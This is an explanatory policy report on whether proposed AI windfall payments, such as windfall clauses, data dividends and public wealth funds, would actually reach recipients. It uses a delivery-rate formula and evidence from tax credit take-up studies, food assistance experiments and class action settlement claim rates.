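# Getting AI windfall benefits to the people they are meant to reach

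## What an AI windfall is, and the steps between a promise and a payment

An AI windfall is an exceptionally large profit or gain in value that comes from advanced artificial intelligence. *The Windfall Clause* (2019), an early policy paper on the subject, counts only profits that a firm could not earn without economically transformative breakthroughs in AI. The definition here also includes gains in value because a company's shares can be worth a great deal before the company earns much, and because several recent plans would hand out shares instead of earnings.

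Companies, politicians and campaigners have proposed many ways of sharing such a windfall with the public. Any of them would have to get the money to people as well as raise it. Governments, courts and companies have long distributed money through tax credits, class action settlements, refund programmes and national cash payments, and part of it regularly fails to arrive.

### The main proposals

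A windfall clause is a commitment a company makes in advance to give away a set share of its profits if they become extremely large. The company owes nothing until then, so the promise costs little to sign. *The Windfall Clause* proposes that the donated money benefit humanity broadly, which leaves open whether any particular person would receive a payment.

A data dividend is a payment to people for the use of data about them or made by them. AI developers train their models on text, images and other work that people produced over centuries, and *Democratising AI* (2023) treats a share of the profits as compensation for that labour.

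A public wealth fund is a publicly owned investment fund whose returns the state can spend or pay to residents. Alaska has funded one with oil revenue for decades and sends its residents a yearly dividend. OpenAI and Senator Bernie Sanders have each proposed a national fund built on AI wealth.

A giver can also place shares directly in personal accounts. In the United States, shares can already go into Trump Accounts, tax-advantaged investment accounts for children that President Donald Trump's 2025 tax law created. *Elon Musk vows a SpaceX share for 'all kids in America'* (Lin, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the rocket company SpaceX promised one new share to every "currently active" Trump Account, and that its chief executive, Elon Musk, promised to match it. *Innovation Accounts should do for the potential AI job wipeout* (Cannon, 2026) calls for similar accounts for adults, with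 a stake in technology stocks.

Finally, an AI company can hold the money in a fund of its own. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced one in October 2026 with 5% of its shares, subject to stockholder approval. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) says the fund "might explore" direct distributions to specific populations.

### What people argued about in 2026

Most of the public argument in 2026 was about which companies should pay and how much. *US officials explore an AI dividend for American households* (Chen, 2026) reported in June that senior officials were considering equity stakes in leading AI companies to share the gains of the boom. Trump talked that month of "giving back something to the public", and according to the magazine Prospect, commentators hurried to look up what a sovereign wealth fund was. A sovereign wealth fund is a state investment fund,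 usually built from a surplus or a commodity windfall, and a public wealth fund is similar. In July, *Americans back sharing AI wealth as debate over industry's economic benefits grows* (Diamant, 2026) reported a poll in which nearly seven in ten Americans supported making AI firms transfer wealth.

The written plans also devote more space to raising the money than to paying it out. Sanders's bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, runs to 38 pages, most of them on the tax, the companies liable for it and the commission that would manage the shares. One paragraph deals with payments to the public, "in such manner as Congress may provide". *The Intelligence Dividend*, a 2026 proposal on the Effective Altruism Forum, revives the windfall clause with exact thresholds. A company would start to owe when its total profits passed 0.25% of gross world product, about $275 billion a year,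 and the rate would climb to 25% on profits above 1%. The proposal calls for a universal, equal dividend from a permanent fund, but acknowledges that the first decade would bring in only low billions and that no dividends would be paid in that time. Yelizarova's *The Missing Institution* argues for a global dividend and carefully examines equity stakes, levies on firms that automate, and taxes on capital income. The essay has much less on how a payment would reach someone in a country whose government, as Yelizarova acknowledges, has little capacity to deliver support on a large scale.

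The vaguest case is the data centre dividend. At the end of September 2026 Trump suggested that technology companies should pay the communities that host their data centres, perhaps through bonuses for teachers or dividends for residents. Prokerala's *Trump pitches dividends from AI data centres* (2026) noted that he announced no formal programme, funding requirement or mechanism for distributing the benefits. Three weeks later, in a post covered by The News International's *Trump calls for data center dividend for local communities* (2026), he said the companies should pay the community, individuals in it, or both. Paying individuals would take more work than paying a town, which has a treasurer and a bank account, because somebody would have to decide who counts as a resident and then find each one.

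Leaving these details open for now is fair, because a list of recipients isn't needed before the money exists, and legislatures often settle the method of payment late. OpenAI describes the ideas in *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) as "intentionally early and exploratory", so Tech Policy Press' *OpenAI's New Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age is a Policymercial* is criticising a draft when it objects to the fund's "vague mechanisms".

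The headline figures assume that the money reaches everyone it is meant for. McNeal (2026), in *US senator thinks AI companies should be paying you thousands*, reports that Sanders's fund would pay everyone in the country $1,000 from a 5% dividend on about $7 trillion, which is $350 billion divided by the whole population. Lin values the SpaceX gift and Musk's match at nearly $18 billion by counting all of the nearly 70 million Trump Accounts, although SpaceX has not said whether unclaimed accounts qualify.

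### The chain

The eligible population is everyone the rules say should receive the benefit, whether or not the payer knows who they are. Six things have to happen for one of those people to get the money.

1. The payer has the person on a usable list, with a correct name and a current address, bank account or other means of contact.
2. The person hears of the benefit and believes that the notice is genuine.
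3. The person claims, which may take a form, a login, a receipt or a trip to an office.
4. The claim passes the payer's checks on identity, eligibility and duplicates.
5. The payer sends the money.
6. The person collects it, by cashing the cheque, accepting the transfer or taking control of the account.

An opt-in distribution gives people nothing until they apply, claim or register, so all six steps apply. In an automatic distribution, the payer works from records it already holds, so recipients don't have to hear about the payment, claim it or pass checks. This removes most of the administrative burden, meaning the time, knowledge, paperwork and stress that claiming involves. Recipients must still be on the payer's list and collect the payment.

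Real schemes mix the two designs. Automatic enrolment created more than 60 million of the Trump Accounts, according to White House figures that Lin cites, but a parent or guardian must still verify their identity and claim the account before they can manage it. Most of the children are therefore on the government's list without any effort from their families, but the families still face steps three and four. A gift limited to "active" accounts could be automatic or opt-in, depending on what the giver means by "active".

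The steps combine into a formula for the delivery rate, the share of the eligible population who end up holding the money:

delivery rate = share listed × share who claim × share who pass checks × share who collect

Listed people are counted as a share of the eligible population, claimants as a share of listed people, approved claimants as a share of claimants, and collectors as a share of approved claimants. Multiplying the four shares gives the share of eligible people who collect, because the intermediate counts cancel. This holds even if the steps are not independent of one another. The claim share includes the effect of whether people hear about the benefit, and the collection share includes the effect of whether the money is sent. When payment is automatic, the claim share is 1.

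Some schemes let unlisted people come forward, perhaps after seeing an advertisement. These people must be included in the count of listed people, or the product comes out too low. Every term should count only eligible people. Leaving out an eligible person is an exclusion error. Paying an ineligible person is an inclusion error, which adds to the number of payments without raising the delivery rate.

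Published figures rarely use the delivery rate, and similar terms are easy to confuse with it. The take-up rate, the nearest equivalent for public benefits, is the share of eligible people who receive the benefit. The collection rate is the share of payments sent that recipients take possession of. The claim rate is ambiguous, since some people measure it against everyone entitled and others against those who received a notice. If 60% of the people on a list hear about a payment and 15% of those who hear file a claim, the claim rate is 9% when measured against everyone listed and 15% when measured against those told.

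### A worked example

The numbers below are invented. They describe two ways of paying the same million eligible people.

| | Opt-in scheme | Automatic scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Listed | 950,000 (0.95) | 850,000 (0.85) |
| Claim | 85,500 (0.09) | 850,000 (1) |
| Pass the checks | 76,950 (0.90) | 850,000 (1) |
| Collect | 61,560 (0.80) | 637,500 (0.75) |
| Delivery rate | about 6% | about 64% |

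The example's figures favour the opt-in scheme wherever that is plausible. Its list is longer, because a list used only to send notices can include people whose bank details the payer lacks. A larger share of its recipients collect the money, because they have just filed a claim with a current address and expect to be paid. These advantages make little difference because only 9% of the people on the list claim. Even with a perfect list, perfect checks and perfect collection, the scheme would reach only 9% of people. To match the automatic scheme with its other figures unchanged, it would need about 93% of the people on its list to claim.

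The automatic scheme also loses people, but at different steps. It misses 150,000 who are not on the list, and another 212,500 never collect the money sent to them. If everyone on the list collected their money, the delivery rate would rise to 85%, and only a better list could raise it further. An opt-in scheme with a low claim share would therefore gain almost nothing from better payment technology, while almost all the possible gains for an automatic scheme come from better payment technology and records.

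### People reached and money paid out

A payer can hand over all the money and still miss almost everyone eligible. In another invented example, a $100 million fund for a million eligible people is split equally among those who claim. If everyone claims, each person gets $100. If one person in twenty claims, 50,000 people get $2,000 each and the other 950,000 get nothing. The payer has then paid out 100% of the money, but the delivery rate is 5%.

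If the payer instead promises a fixed $100 to each claimant, and the same 50,000 people claim, the payer spends $5 million and $95 million stays in the fund. The delivery rate is still 5%, but the share of money paid out falls from 100% to 5%.

An announcement that a fund has "distributed" its money therefore does not show how many people it reached. The payer's incentives also depend on how the money is divided. With an equal split, low claiming costs the payer nothing and makes the average payment look generous, while with a fixed sum per person it reduces the total the payer owes. The SpaceX gift is of the second kind, with one share for each qualifying account, so its total cost will fall with every account that does not qualify.

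A delivery rate counts people when they receive a benefit, so even a high rate does not show whether they keep it. After the fall of the Soviet Union, Russia gave its citizens vouchers for shares in state companies. Yelizarova recounts that most people, short of cash and unfamiliar with markets, sold them cheaply to brokers, and that ownership ended up highly concentrated. Under the rules for Trump Accounts, families generally cannot sell donated stock for five years, or until the account's childhood growth period ends if that comes sooner. This guards against quick sales, but it also means that a family that needs money now cannot use the gift.

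### Five questions for any proposal

A plan to pay out a windfall should name an existing record to use as its list of recipients, such as a tax file, a customer database or a population register, and give some idea of who is missing from it. "Every citizen" describes who is eligible but doesn't provide a list.

If recipients must do anything to get the payment, the claim term in the formula falls below 1 because some of them will not do it. The size of the loss depends on how much the payer asks for and how well people understand the offer.

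The payment method matters because bank transfers, posted cheques, prepaid cards and shares in locked accounts each fail for different people.

The residual is the money left in a fund once the deadlines for claims and payments have passed. It may go back to the payer, to the state, to the people who did claim, or, under an arrangement lawyers call cy pres, to organisations whose work is thought to serve the intended recipients. If it goes back to the payer, the payer gains from every person who fails to collect.

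Calculating a delivery rate requires counts of the people who are eligible, listed, claiming, approved and paid. A person counts as paid only once they have collected the payment. The payer usually has the last four counts, but the number of eligible people often has to come from somebody else, because the payer's records cannot show how many people are missing from them.

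## Why people do not claim money they are entitled to

The opt-in scheme in the worked example had a delivery rate of 6%, mainly because few people on its list claimed. Real claim shares vary widely. One of the best measured is for the Earned Income Tax Credit, a yearly US government payment to workers on low and middle incomes. By December 2024, about 23 million workers and families had received roughly $64 billion, an average of $2,743 each, according to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax office.

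About one in five people eligible for the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC) do not receive it, though the credit dates from 1975. People must file a tax return to get it, and many who qualify earn too little to have to file one. To estimate take-up, the Census Bureau and the IRS use survey answers to work out who qualifies, then look up the same people in tax records. The IRS's *EITC participation rates by state* gives the latest official rate as 78%, for tax year 2022. A second estimate, based on a different survey, is 80.8%, little changed from 79.4% in 2014.

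People who file with software or a paid preparer rarely miss the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC). Schafer, Cornwall and Yeh (2024), in *Tax Year 2022 EITC Credits and Deductions Gap Estimate for Filers*, counted 452,000 returns from people who seemed to qualify but did not claim, against about 22 million that claimed. Among returns that seemed to qualify, 98% of those prepared with software or by a paid preparer claimed the credit, compared with 57% of those that people filled in themselves on paper. Software asks the questions that decide eligibility, while someone with a paper form has to know the credit exists and work through the rules. Most of the millions who miss the credit must therefore be people who don't file a return.

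Some other tax benefits have lower take-up. The IRS estimates that 6.0 million taxpayers missed $6.3 billion in education credits for 2022, about a third of the money available, while 8.6 million claimed $12.7 billion.

### Two accounts of claiming

The standard economic account treats claiming as a comparison. A person claims when

p × B > L + A + S

In a simple model, a person claims a benefit when pB is greater than L + A + S. B is the payment and p is the person's own estimate of the chance of receiving it. L is the cost of learning about the benefit and its rules, A is the cost of applying in time, travel and paperwork, and S is the cost of the stigma, or shame, of asking. For example, a person might think there is an even chance that an offer of $100 is real, and value their time at $20 an hour. The claim is then worth $50 to them. If L and S are zero, they would fill in a two-hour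 form, which costs them $40 in time, but not a three-hour form, which costs $60.

Behavioural economists doubt that people carefully weigh a benefit against the trouble of claiming it, or use the right numbers when they do. Some people never open the letter. Others think it is a fraud, misread the rules and decide they don't qualify, or mean to post the form and never do. Finkelstein and Notowidigdo's *Take-Up and Targeting* (2019) includes such mistakes in the economic model by multiplying the benefit by (1 + ε). When ε is 0, the person values the benefit correctly, and when it is −0.5, the person acts as if the benefit were worth half as much.

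If the economic account is right, people should ignore small payments and claim large ones, because claiming takes roughly as much time and effort whatever the amount. On the behavioural account, the amount matters less than whether people notice and understand the offer, so a confusing form can stop someone from claiming thousands of dollars.

Both accounts suggest that take-up of one-off payments will be low. On the economic account, people who learn the rules benefit from that effort only once, whereas with a yearly payment they benefit every year. On the behavioural account, people have no time to form a habit of claiming or to hear about the payment from a neighbour who claimed last year. If people forget to claim, the payer can raise take-up somewhat by writing to them again.

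The economic and behavioural accounts differ most on whether poor people will claim. In the economic account, poor people should claim most readily, because an extra $100 is worth more to them and an hour spent applying costs them less in lost wages. Behavioural economists argue that poverty itself uses up attention, so the people who need the money most are the most likely to miss out on it.

### A second letter from the tax office

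Bhargava and Manoli (2015), in *Psychological Frictions and the Incomplete Take-Up of Social Benefits*, tested these ideas on 35,050 people in California. All of them had filed a tax return for 2009 and appeared to qualify for the Earned Income Tax Credit, but none had claimed it, even after a first IRS notice. The typical person had an income of about $14,000 and stood to receive more than $500. To claim the credit, they had to sign a one-page worksheet and mail it back in a stamped envelope.

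In November 2010 the IRS wrote to all of them again, and the researchers randomly varied the contents. Of those sent the plainest mailing, which had a short notice and a short worksheet, 23% responded. The table shows the effect of each change to that mailing.

| Change to the plain mailing | Effect on response, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Dense two-sided notice, much like the original | −6 |
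| Longer worksheet with extra eligibility questions | −4 |
| Maximum possible payment in the headline | +8 |
| Estimate of the time the form takes | −1 |
| Promise of no penalty for honest mistakes | no clear effect |
| "Good news" message on the envelope | no clear effect |
| Flyer explaining the credit | −4 |
| Headline describing the credit as earned by hard work | no clear effect |
| Headline saying that four in five people claim | −4 |

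The response rate was 14% with the dense notice and the longer worksheet, and 31% with the plain notice and the maximum payment in the headline. The longer worksheet's extra questions were unnecessary, because tax records already showed that everyone in the sample met those conditions. The economic account does not easily explain the gap, because the payment and the work of claiming it were nearly the same in both cases.

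Attempts to reduce stigma, fear of penalties and worry about time had no effect or backfired. In an online survey of 2,800 people, Bhargava and Manoli found that respondents already thought the form was quick to complete and claiming was respectable. The dense notice made readers less likely to answer a question about the credit correctly, but it didn't make claiming seem like more work. Bhargava and Manoli conclude that confusion and low awareness, rather than stigma, keep people from claiming. The evidence on penalties is weaker, because the message may have failed to reduce people's fear. Survey respondents put the chance of an audit at 23%, when it was about 2%, so a better message might still reduce that fear.

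People sometimes responded less when the payment was larger. Among people with children, whose credits averaged about $1,500, 16% responded, compared with 25% of people without children, whose credits averaged about $250. Among people with one or two children, a headline figure of $3,043 raised the response by 13 percentage points, but figures above $5,000 raised it by only 4 to 6. Bhargava and Manoli suggest that some readers thought they would have heard of a payment that large, and so concluded they were not eligible.

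The size of the benefit may still matter. Everyone in the sample had already passed up two chances to claim, and people with children also had to list each child on the worksheet. Across the whole eligible population, the IRS estimated that 81% of people with children claimed in 2005, compared with 56% of people without children, whose credit is far smaller. The economic account fits that broad pattern, but the behavioural account better explains why the remaining people do not claim.

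The two letters together brought claims from a little over half of the people the IRS wrote to. If everyone had received the best version of the second letter, the total would have been just under 60%. These people had not claimed on their tax returns, so people who had not already missed a chance to claim might respond better. But the IRS was well known, had already checked eligibility and asked for one signed page, and at least four in ten people still did not reply.

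The second letter also had some effect a year later. In the tax year after the experiment, 24.5% of the group claimed the credit, compared with 15.8% in the year before the experiment. A letter about a one-off payment could not have this later effect, because there would be no payment to claim the next year.

### Information, with and without help

The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program, often called food stamps, helps Americans on low incomes buy food. In 2012, according to figures Finkelstein and Notowidigdo cite, 83% of eligible people received it, but only 42% of eligible older people did. Applying takes much more work than filling in the tax worksheet. Applicants must complete a long form, send proof of identity, residence, income and expenses, and have an interview. According to a survey from the late 1990s, this took about five hours.

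Finkelstein and Notowidigdo ran their experiment in Pennsylvania in 2016, with 31,888 people aged 60 or over. All had Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, which made them likely to qualify for food assistance, and none was receiving it. The researchers divided them at random into three equal groups:

- One group heard nothing.
- One group received a letter, and usually a reminder postcard, from the state's Department of Human Services, with the department's telephone number.
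- One group received almost the same letter and postcard, but with the number of Benefits Data Trust, a non-profit organisation. Its staff filled in the application over the phone, advised on documents and dealt with later questions from the state.

Nine months later, 6% of the people who heard nothing had enrolled, compared with 11% of those who got only information and 18% of those who were also offered help. About 30% of people in each of the two letter groups called, but 45% of callers with help enrolled, compared with 23% of those without it. The state approved about three-quarters of applications in every group, so the help worked mostly by getting more people to apply.

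Enrolment was 11% when a reminder postcard followed the letter and 9% when it didn't, which suggests that some people don't enrol because they forget. Information alone cost about $20 for each extra person enrolled. Adding help raised this to about $60, but it also brought in people whom a letter alone would not have.

Finkelstein and Notowidigdo used the results to calculate how badly people would have to misjudge the benefit to not apply. Someone entitled to a typical payment would receive $6,408 over three years, so with a three-in-four chance of approval, applying was worth $4,806. Applying took about five hours, worth around $75 at about twice the minimum wage. If people judged the benefit correctly, stigma would have to be as bad as losing about $4,700 to keep them from applying. If only the time put them off, they would have to undervalue the benefit by about 98%, as if they had almost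 no chance of getting the money or had never heard of the programme. The researchers think misjudgement is more likely than stigma on that scale. The calculation somewhat exaggerates the mistake, because having Medicaid is only a rough guide to eligibility and some people may have been right not to apply.

### Messages that changed nothing

Both experiments encouraged governments to try nudges, small changes in how a choice is presented without changing the rewards. *Can Nudges Increase Take-Up of the EITC?* (Linos, Prohofsky and colleagues, 2022) reports six later randomised trials of nudges on people in California who might not be filing tax returns. The trials ran in 2018 and 2019, and the largest included more than a million households. The state tax agency, county welfare offices and a non-profit group sent messages urging people to file a return and claim the federal credit and California's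 own version.

The trials tested 21 versions of the message, sent by letter or text, each against no message. Some gave the average credit or an estimate of the recipient's own credit. Some gave the address of a free tax preparation site or a hotline number. Others used formal, official layouts in case people mistook an offer of free money for a scam. One trial included only households that had filed no state tax return in the previous three years.

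No version of the messages detectably raised the share of households that filed or claimed. In the three largest trials, the researchers could rule out a gain of even half a percentage point. People did read the messages, and in one trial about 10% of recipients followed the link in the text. A personal estimate of the credit raised that share from 8.7% to 11.6% but did not produce more claims. Interest in the money was apparently not enough to get more people to file a tax return.

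Linos and colleagues consider several explanations for why people did not file tax returns to claim their credits. Some credits were too small to bother with, but three-quarters of the non-filers whose eligibility the researchers could estimate qualified for more than $300, enough to cover a paid preparer. People may have thought the offer was too good to be true, whoever sent it. Some families may have feared that immigration authorities would use their tax returns. The researchers favour the explanation that filing a return for the first time is a large task, and that a message pointing to help elsewhere does not reduce the work.

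### Why contact with the tax office matters

People who got the earlier letters had less left to do than people who got the later Californian messages. The Californians in Bhargava and Manoli's experiment had already filed a return, so the IRS knew their income and could send them a form that needed little more than a signature. The older people in Pennsylvania faced a long application, but those offered help could complete much of it in one or two phone calls. People who got the later Californian messages had to gather documents and file a return, sometimes with an office they had never dealt with. Free help was available, but they had to seek it out, often at a particular place and time.

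Contact with another part of government was not enough to get people to claim. In two of the six trials, county offices sent the messages to food assistance recipients whom they already texted regularly, and the messages still had no effect. In one of these trials, 74% of the people had filed a tax return the year before. It seems that the payer itself must hold the information a claim requires, because only then can it reduce the claim to a signature.

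Some of the difference between the experiments' results comes from who was in their samples. Bhargava and Manoli's sample contained only people who seemed eligible and had not claimed. Four of the later trials used a marketing company's list, which had little information on income, so many recipients may not have qualified or would have claimed anyway. Any effect on the remaining recipients would look smaller when averaged over everyone. The two trials with food assistance recipients had better income data and also found no effect, though they were smaller and could only rule out gains of more than about 1 to 1.5 percentage points.

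An office that already holds the necessary information may not need a claim. Bhargava and Manoli note that around 1990 the IRS sent the credit to people who had filed a return and appeared eligible but had not claimed it.

### The case for hassle

Some economists defend making benefits somewhat difficult to claim. Their argument, which Finkelstein and Notowidigdo trace to the 1970s and 1980s, is that a difficult application is a cheap way to find out who really needs the money. A payer with limited funds cannot observe need directly, so a capable, well-paid worker could cut their hours, fall below the income limit and collect a benefit meant for someone else. That worker loses more by waiting and filling in forms, because their time is worth more. If people also judge correctly whether applying is worthwhile, the ones who give up are those to whom the money matters least. The payer can then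 give more to each remaining applicant for the same total cost.

The evidence on whether hassle deters the better-off is mixed. In Pennsylvania it did, since people who enrolled after getting a letter or an offer of help were less needy, and on average healthier, than those who enrolled unprompted. Monthly benefits, which fall as income rises, averaged $146 among enrollees who got neither, $115 among those who got a letter and $101 among those offered help.

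The 70% who never called were worse off than the callers. They had higher expected benefits, and their health care had cost an average of $13,656 in the previous year, compared with $7,316 for callers. Having to open a letter and make a phone call seems to have screened out sicker and poorer people. Bhargava and Manoli found the same pattern with confusing text. Among people with children, the simpler notice raised responses by 8.4 percentage points in the poorer half of the sample and by 3.6 in the better-off half.

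The assumption that people weigh costs and benefits correctly is less plausible. If someone passes up an expected $4,806 to save about $75 worth of time, we can infer very little from that about how much they need the money. Finkelstein and Notowidigdo still find that it matters who enrols. They estimate that each public dollar spent through the information letter was worth 93 cents to people entitled to typical benefits and 52 cents to people entitled only to the minimum. Much of the gap comes from the cost of processing an application, which is about $267 whatever the size of the benefit.

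### Hassle in a dividend for everyone

Making a benefit a hassle to claim makes sense only if the payer wants to separate one group from another. A dividend meant for every resident has no residents to screen out, so every eligible person who gives up is an exclusion error. It also has no income limit, so nobody can gain by working less to qualify, which is the problem hassle was meant to solve.

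The experiments give little reason to expect that the people who gave up on a claim form would be mostly rich, so the form is hard to defend as a way to save the cost of paying people who don't need the dividend. A government that wants to give rich people less can tax the dividend, using income records it already holds. If the fund is split equally among claimants, requiring a form also moves money from people who missed the notice to people who saw it, whatever their incomes.

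Processing applications would also be expensive for a payment of this size. In the food assistance study, processing cost $267 per application, more than a quarter of the $1,000 that Sanders's fund would pay each person. A dividend needs fewer checks than food assistance, so the cost should be lower, but it would still need some protection against false and duplicate claims.

The argument is stronger for a windfall fund that pays a particular group, such as workers who have lost their jobs to automation, because the fund has to decide who qualifies and may not be able to tell who is in need. It would still have to choose its hurdles carefully. In these experiments, confusing forms and unanswered letters kept out poorer and sicker people, while a long application mostly kept out people who stood to receive smaller benefits.

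## Claim rates in class action settlements

A class action settlement is closer to what several AI proposals describe than tax credits or food assistance, which are government programmes that pay year after year. In a settlement, a company pays a fixed sum, a very large group has a right to share it, and each person gets one chance to collect.

### How a settlement pays a large group

A class action is a lawsuit that a few people bring on behalf of everyone with the same complaint. Most end in a settlement, which a judge must approve. The money then has to reach the people covered, most of whom never asked anyone to sue for them.

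An administrator, usually a firm that specialises in this work, builds a class list from the company's customer records and any other sources it can find. Under US federal rules, every member whom the parties can identify with reasonable effort should get an individual notice by letter, postcard or email. Advertisements are used to reach the rest. The notice explains the settlement and gives a deadline for leaving the class, and anyone who leaves keeps the right to sue separately. The settlement binds everyone else, including people who never open the notice.

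Many settlements, known as claims-made settlements, pay only the members who send in a claim form by a deadline. Members usually have to give contact details and sign a statement that they belong to the class, and sometimes they must also provide proof of purchase. The administrator checks the forms and rejects any that are incomplete, inconsistent or false. A member who ignores the notice gets no money and still gives up the right to sue.

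Some settlements pay each claimant a fixed amount. In others the claimants share a fund pro rata, in proportion to some measure of each person's stake:

payment to one claimant = (fund − costs) × claimant's weight ÷ total weight of all valid claims

If every weight is 1, the shares are equal. A settlement over Facebook users' privacy weighted each share by the number of months the person had an active account, so someone with ten years got twice as much as someone with five.

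In a direct settlement, class members don't have to file a claim form. The administrator uses the company's records to post cheques or credit accounts, which works when the company knows who its customers are and what each of them lost. Banks that charged improper overdraft fees usually have this information, but companies that sold groceries through supermarkets usually don't. In most consumer cases the records are incomplete.

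### The Federal Trade Commission's study

*Consumers and Class Actions* (2019) is a report by staff of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency. The staff ordered seven of the country's largest settlement administrators to hand over data on their ten largest consumer settlements in each of 2013, 2014 and 2015. The final sample had 149 settlements. In 119 of them everyone had to file a claim to be paid, in 21 the administrator paid everyone directly, and nine used both methods.

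The staff measured the claim rate as claims filed divided by people sent an individual notice. Across the 116 settlements that required claims and had usable figures, the median rate was 9%. The rate was 2% or less in the bottom tenth of settlements and 34% or more in the top tenth. The mean weighted by the number of people notified was 4%, lower than the median because the biggest settlements tended to have the lowest rates. A payment to a whole country would be bigger than any of these settlements.

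The staff left out eight other settlements with claim rates above 100%, including one above 3,000%. In those cases, many people who had received no individual notice filed claims, so the company's list must have covered only a small part of the class.

The rate varied with the form of the notice.

| Notice | Median claim rate | Weighted mean |
|---|---|---|
| Letter, usually with a claim form | 16% | 10% |
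| Postcard | 7% | 6% |
| Email | 2% | 3% |
| One round of notices | 8% | 4% |
| Two or more rounds | 17% | 9% |

Postcards with a detachable claim form had a weighted mean claim rate of 10%, about the same as letters, compared with 5% for postcards without one. Emails were cheap, but few people read them. Recipients opened 14% of emails in the ten settlements with data on opens, and clicked a link in 4% of emails in the four with data on clicks.

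The amount of money made little difference to claim rates. The rate was 6% where the typical payment was under $10 and 7% where it was over $200. Half of the settlements paid a typical claimant $69 or more. The staff suggest that many people never learned the amount, since about a third of the notices gave no estimate. Claim rates were about 10 percentage points higher for notices that prominently used a dollar figure or plain words such as "refund" or "cash", after adjusting for the other features the staff could measure.

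### From notice to cashed cheque

Administrators approved 86% of claims, and claimants cashed 77% of the cheques they were sent. These are also weighted means, so they can be used with the 4% claim rate in the delivery formula. Out of 1,000 people notified, about 40 claimed, 34 had their claims approved and 26 cashed a cheque. These counts are approximate because the three rates come from slightly different sets of settlements.

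In the settlements that paid people directly, recipients cashed 55% of the cheques. They cashed 39% of cheques under $10 but 81% of those between $50 and $100.

Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, cited the low claim rates and high cashing rates as a reason to avoid claim forms wherever possible. The comparison supports this advice but overstates the gain from direct payment. Companies pay directly when they have good records, so a company with poor records could not expect to reach 55% by switching. The 55% also excludes people missing from the company's records. Still, the gap is about twentyfold, so the claim form is the main cause unless poor records account for nearly all of it.

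### How people read the notices

The FTC staff also ran an experiment in January 2018 with 8,000 adults from an internet panel. Each person saw an image of an inbox containing a notice about an invented lawsuit settlement, which offered a $100 refund for a product called Jet, and then an image of the email itself. The staff randomly varied the email's sender, subject line and layout, and whether it carried a court seal.

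When people saw only their inbox, 38% understood what the email was about. After they saw the full email, 49% did, and 41% could correctly say how to get the refund. The rest often mistook it for advertising.

Changes that made the notice clearer in one way often made it worse in another. People better understood a subject line that mentioned the class action, but fewer said they would open the email. A long email in formal legal language helped people see that it concerned a settlement or refund. A short version with bullet points helped them see what to do next but also made them more suspicious.

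Leaving the refund amount out of the subject line improved both understanding and willingness to open the email. But in the tax office's letters to Californians, a large sum in the headline raised responses. This is probably because a large sum is credible in a letter from the tax office but looks like spam in an email about an unfamiliar company. In October 2019, speakers at an FTC workshop proposed a government website to publicise settlements and show that they are genuine, according to Bloomberg Law's *Class Settlement Portal, Other Innovations Could Improve Payouts* (2019).

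The panel members volunteered, received about $2 each and knew they were taking a survey, so they probably paid more attention than people receiving a real email would. The staff warn against applying the percentages to the whole population, but random assignment makes the comparisons between versions of the email reliable.

### How far the figures can be trusted

The study of settlements did not use random assignment, so other differences between settlements could explain its results. For example, companies that send letters with claim forms may know their customers better than companies that send emails, and that alone could raise claims. The results for plain wording and for second rounds of notices, which only 15 settlements used, have the same problem. The staff found no clear link between claim rates and the length of the form or the proof it asked for, but this analysis covered only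 51 settlements and included 17 factors, too many for so few cases. The experiments on tax credits and food assistance are much better evidence that paperwork discourages people from claiming.

The sample consists mainly of each administrator's largest consumer cases, so it does not represent all settlements. The claim rate also divides claims by notices, so claims from people who saw only an advertisement make it too high, and notices to people who turn out not to qualify make it too low.

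Other evidence points to similar rates. The FTC staff cite a 2015 Consumer Financial Protection Bureau study that found a median claim rate of 8% across 105 settlements over financial products. They also cite a study of 15 overdraft settlements. Only two of those settlements required claims, and their compensation rates were 1.76% and 7.39%. The legal scholar Brian Fitzpatrick, who co-wrote the overdraft study, called the FTC's work the best ever done on claim rates.

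### Equifax and Facebook

Three large cases about personal data each had a class of millions of people, and they are the nearest precedent for paying the public for the use of its data.

A breach at the credit bureau Equifax exposed the personal data of 147 million Americans. Consumer Action's *Class actions* reports that the settlement offered them four years of free credit monitoring or cash, and that the estimated cash payment had fallen to 14 cents per person. Even a very short form is not worth filling in for that amount.

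Facebook's Illinois settlement paid far more. Illinois law requires a company to get consent before it collects biometric data, and users there sued Facebook for making digital templates of their faces from photographs. Judge James Donato rejected a first deal, partly because it paid too little, and then approved one for $650 million. He put the claim rate at about 22% and the payment at no less than $345 each in his *Order re Final Approval, Attorneys’ Fees and Costs, and Incentive Awards* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2021). At $345 each, the fund could have paid at most 1.9 million people.

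Donato had told the two sides that post and newspaper advertisements would not be enough. They sent emails for 12.3 million accounts, followed by reminders. When they found that Gmail had filed 5.7 million emails as spam, they got Google to fix it. Facebook also placed notices in users' news feeds and notification menus, which reached 9.1 million people and had a click-through rate of 30%. The form asked only for basic account details, and claimants could choose a cheque, a bank transfer or one of two payment apps. On the advice of the behavioural economist Dan Ariely, anyone trying to leave the website without claiming had to click a button acknowledging that their share would go to other people.

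Donato credited these measures for the high rate, but nobody tested them one at a time, so how much each contributed is unknown. The 22% must be a share of a group smaller than the accounts emailed. If at most 1.9 million people claimed, that is no more than about 15% of the number of accounts, some of which may have belonged to people outside the class.

Facebook's later settlement, for $725 million, concerned the sharing of users' data with outside companies, including the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. It covered everyone in the United States who had used Facebook between May 2007 and December 2022. Bloomberg Law's *Facebook’s $725 Million Cambridge Analytica Deal Gets Final OK* (2023) gives an estimate of 250 to 280 million people. The *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2023), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, records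 that notices in the app and in advertisements reached more than 93% of a target audience of 253 million, an average of more than three times each.

Facebook's $725 million privacy settlement drew 17,762,467 claims, which a lawyer for the users, quoted in Angeion Group's *‘Blown Away’*, called the most ever submitted in a class action. That was still only 6% to 7% of the class. Very few people can have missed every notice, so most of those who did not claim must have seen one and either ignored it or not taken it in. OpenClassActions' *$725M Facebook Privacy Settlement (Closed)*, a page on a site that lists settlements, puts the payment at about $27, possibly less. Appeals held up the money until February 2025, more than two years after the parties signed the agreement.

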